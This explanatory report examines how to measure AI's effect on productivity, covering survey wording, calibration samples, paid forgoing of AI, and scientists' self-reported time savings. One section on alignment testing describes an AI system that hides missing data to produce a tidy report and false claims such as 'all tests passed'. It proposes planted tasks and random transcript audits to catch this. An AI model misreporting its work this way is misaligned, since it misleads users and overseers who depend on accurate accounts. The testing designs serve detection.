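Complete logs can correct for selective memory. A useful log includes abandoned attempts, the time people spent writing prompts and checking answers, and every human intervention. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

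In the same study's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. That answer is much less informative than the logs because it doesn't show which requests went well. But the logs are also hard to interpret, since a scientist who doesn't follow up may have been satisfied, checked the answer elsewhere or given up. Logs also contain patients' details and unpublished ideas, so many employers would let outsiders read only a small sample, if any.

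### Asking a question that people can answer

A survey about speed should specify whether it covers the tasks people would have done without AI or the ones they do now, because extras that take little time with AI, like the analyst's dashboards, can inflate the figure for current tasks. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of her week on one such extra, a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of her work. On that week's tasks she is 3.9 times as fast (0.9 + 30 × 0.1). METR suspects that Anthropic's staff had their current tasks in mind when they answered its surveys, which would inflate their answers. METR prefers to ask about value, but value is harder to estimate.

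"Without AI" also needs a definition, since it could mean without a chatbot, without any automated help or with last year's model. A better question would be: "Think of the three largest pieces of work you finished last week. How many hours would each have taken with your usual software but no AI?" Respondents would still have to guess, but they would all be estimating the same quantity.

Careful questions make a survey longer, which can tire respondents. In METR's survey of technical workers, many participants complained of fatigue, and about two-thirds triggered at least one of METR's flags for odd answers. Most flags were minor, and METR removed only ten of 359 people. The most common problem was that participants divided their working time in ways that couldn't add up. Asking for the same quantity in two ways can expose such confusion, but two consistent answers can both be wrong.

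For predictions, respondents should give a percentage instead of ticking a box. Anthropic's lowest option covered both a 1% chance and a 49% chance. Percentages also let researchers score people afterwards. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 5% chance has a squared error of 0.0025, and someone who gave it 40% has an error of 0.16. A score on one event proves little, but scores on 30 would give some idea of whose predictions deserve weight.

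The question "How much time did AI save you?" assumes that AI saved some, so a more neutral wording is "Did AI save you time, take extra time or make no difference?" To measure how much the wording matters, researchers can randomly give each version to half of the respondents and compare the answers. They should also follow up with respondents who gave opposing answers, and avoid telling respondents which answer would trigger a company rule.

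Respondents should declare whether they own shares in the AI company, chose the tool or have a boss who tracks how much they use it. Readers can then compare the answers of these groups, though declarations don't remove the bias. If shareholders report a fourfold gain and everyone else a twofold one, the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because the shareholders may also use the tool more.

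### Whether managers know better

METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. It expects managers and researchers to give more grounded and less biased answers, because they aren't rating themselves and are closer to decisions about whether AI is worth its cost.

An October 2026 survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company, gives some reason for doubt. It covered 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of staff below them. Executives were also more likely to say they always or usually fact-check its output (81%, against 71% of workers). Yet they were 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted,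 according to Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*.

Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks this is partly because leaders need summaries, which AI is good at, while their staff handle the details, where its gaps show. He told Peck about technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it quickly into a working product. These executives would probably overestimate how much AI speeds up the rest of the work, because they have seen it do the part it does fastest.

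The Charter survey doesn't refute METR's advice, because it asked people about their own decisions rather than how much AI helps their teams, and it measured the trust they reported rather than how they acted. Trusting a machine over oneself can also be sensible, as it would have been for the clinicians who overruled better formulas. But METR hasn't tested whether managers' estimates are more accurate, and the managers in Charter's sample reported as much trust as the executives. Many managers also have a stake in the answer, because they bought the tool or promised savings from it.

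A company would do better to ask managers about things they can see, such as whether projects finished earlier or whether they hired fewer people, and to ask staff about individual tasks. Productivity researchers with access to work records seem a safer source than either. To learn whom to believe, a company could collect estimates from all three groups and compare them with measurements from the same teams.

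### Paying people to give up AI

An offer of money can test how much people value AI, but only if the offer is real. In METR's survey, some people said they would give up more than their entire estimated pay to keep AI for a month, which was easy to say because they would not have to pay.

METR suggests actually taking away people's access to AI, with some probability. One way is to ask each person for the smallest payment she would accept to give up AI for a month, then draw a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she gets the offered amount and loses access. Otherwise she keeps access and isn't paid.

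This design rewards a professional for honestly stating the least she would accept to give up AI. Suppose keeping AI is worth $2,000 to her. If she asks for $3,000 to give it up and the offer is $2,500, she misses a deal that would have left her $500 better off. If she asks for $1,000 and the offer is $1,500, she has to give up AI for $500 less than it is worth to her.

The random offers also create an experiment. Among people who named the same price, chance alone decides who loses access, so researchers can compare how much those who lose it and those who keep it get done over the next month. If some offers are very high, the experiment will include even enthusiasts who would turn down an ordinary trial. Those offers make the experiment expensive, and the participants' employers would have to agree to it.

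The amount of salary people would give up to keep AI doesn't necessarily reflect how much it speeds up their work, and neither does a developer's refusal to work without it. METR suggests also asking employers, who get much of the benefit, what they would accept to go without AI, and asking staff how much they value other tools that help them work. METR's median respondent would give up 29% of their salary for AI, but that figure would be less impressive if people would give up just as much for their calendar.

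### Correcting reports with a calibration sample

A calibration sample combines a cheap survey with a small number of expensive measurements. Suppose 300 people report that AI saves them an average of 40% of their time, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Researchers also ask the same question of a separate random sample of 40 people from the same workforce, then measure how much time AI saves them by randomly assigning their tasks to be done with or without it. The 40 reports exceed the measured savings by an average of 28 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 25.

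corrected saving = 40 − 28 = 12%

standard error = √(30²/300 + 25²/40) = 4.3 points

95% interval = 12 ± 1.96 × 4.3, or about 4% to 20%

The survey alone would have given an estimated saving of 40%, plus or minus about three points. That margin leaves out the bias respondents share, which can be estimated from the 40 measurements. The main source of uncertainty is now those measurements. Surveying 3,000 people instead of 300 would move each end of the interval by less than a point, while measuring 160 people instead of 40 would narrow it to about 7% to 17%.

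Sometimes the survey isn't worth using. If the measured savings of the 40 people had a standard deviation of 20 points, their plain average would have a standard error of 3.2 points (20 ÷ √40), smaller than the corrected estimate's 4.3. The correction improves on the plain average only if people who report larger savings tend to have larger measured savings. With these numbers, the standard deviation of the measured savings must be above about 27 points.

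The correction also assumes that the 300 and the 40 come from the same population, answer the same question and exaggerate by the same amount on average. The 40 should therefore give their answers before they learn that anyone will check them. Otherwise they may answer more carefully than the 300, and the correction will be too small. The measurements must cover the same tasks as the reports. They can be imprecise for each person, because random errors largely cancel in the average, but they can't be consistently too high or too low.

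Selection violates the first assumption. Suppose the workforce contains ordinary users and enthusiasts, and every enthusiast refuses to be measured because being measured would mean working without AI.

| Group | Share | Reported saving | Real saving | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 75% | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| Enthusiasts | 25% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 16.5% | 23.5 points |

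The researchers would see only the 28 points and conclude that AI saves 12%, when it really saves 16.5%. If the enthusiasts were saving only 20%, the real average would be 6.5%, and 12% would be too high. Measuring more ordinary users would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Higher pay can persuade some of the enthusiasts to take part. Researchers should also compare the answers of people who refuse and people who agree, and recalculate the saving under different assumptions about the people they couldn't measure. TFD did something similar for the missing tasks in METR's follow-up.

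Even without refusals, a small sample may contain too few of the people who most affect the average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 38,375 American adults. About 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. A random sample of 40 workers would include about four of them. It would be better to measure extra people from that group and give each of them less weight in the average.

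### Designs that bear on alignment

Most of these designs measure capability. A trial can show that a system halves the time a task takes, but not whether the system misreports its work when nobody is checking.

To check whether an AI system will mislead people to win their approval, testers can plant an opportunity for it to do so. For example, they might ask for a sales report when half the rows in the sales file are missing. An honest system mentions the gap, while one that produces whatever people approve of may fill it in and deliver a tidy report. Because the testers know about the missing rows, they don't have to rely on a user's impression. They can also give the report to a user who doesn't know and find out whether she would have noticed.

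If a system misleads nobody in 60 planted tasks, its true rate of misleading people on tasks of this kind is probably below 5% (3 ÷ 60, a standard approximation). It may behave worse outside the test if it recognised the tasks as planted, so planted tasks should look like the rest of the week's work.

Researchers can also audit transcripts without planting anything. They need to choose the transcripts at random because complaints include only the failures that somebody noticed. Reviewers also need the files and logs, since they can't tell from a transcript alone whether a claim like "all tests passed" is true. By the same approximation, finding no failures in 300 transcripts would put the failure rate below about 1%, but putting it below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 transcripts with no failures. Random audits therefore suit common failures, such as overstated results, while rare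 and dangerous ones call for a targeted search like the one Anthropic ran after its cybersecurity incidents.

Incident reports are far more useful when someone also counts the tasks. Suppose one department reports 12 incidents in 4,000 tasks and another reports three in 300. The first has more incidents but a lower rate (0.3% against 1%). Now suppose a test with planted errors finds that the first department catches only a quarter of failures, while the second catches nearly all of them. The first department's real rate is then about 1.2%, which is worse than the second's. Planting errors is also worth the trouble because a department that punishes people for reporting will otherwise look the safest.

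### Seven hours a week

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report one of the year's most prominent claims of this kind. The 637 American and British scientists they surveyed said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. The study also covers 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised AI models, but the seven-hour figure comes from the scientists' survey answers, not from a measurement of the time they saved.

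The average may not describe scientists in general. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The average also covers only scientists who reported a net saving, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If, say, a fifth of the 637 reported no net saving, the average for the whole group would be about 5.6 hours.

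Each scientist also had to imagine a week without AI. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing 47 hours' work in 40, or working about 1.2 times as fast. The median speedup in METR's survey was 3 times, which would mean doing 120 hours' work in 40. More than a third of METR's respondents were academics or PhD students, but many were software engineers or other heavy users of AI, and the figure is a median rather than an average. Even so, the gap is so wide that part of it probably comes from asking one group for hours saved and the other for a multiple.

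Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. THE Journal describes the savings as net, which suggests that respondents had already subtracted the checking time. If they hadn't, someone who reports saving seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking saves only about five and a quarter.

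It is also unclear how much the saved time is worth. The scientists said they put most of it back into research, but 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't look at the quality of those hypotheses. About half of respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A scientist could save seven hours a week and spend them on hypotheses that her laboratory never tests.

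Many of the researchers work for Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists. That is a reason to be cautious about the seven-hour figure and to give somewhat more credence to the less flattering findings about checking, backlogs and safer projects. None of these findings shows whether the systems are aligned. The time spent checking suggests that scientists don't simply trust the output, but it doesn't show how often the output was wrong or how many errors they missed.

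The survey is still decent evidence that many scientists find AI useful, since nearly half of those surveyed use it every day. To find out whether the seven-hour saving is roughly right, Codreanu and colleagues could draw 40 of the 637 respondents at random, including people who reported no saving. For two months, a coin flip would decide whether the scientists could use AI for each literature search, analysis or draft. They would log their time, including time spent checking, and their colleagues would rate the results without knowing which work involved AI.
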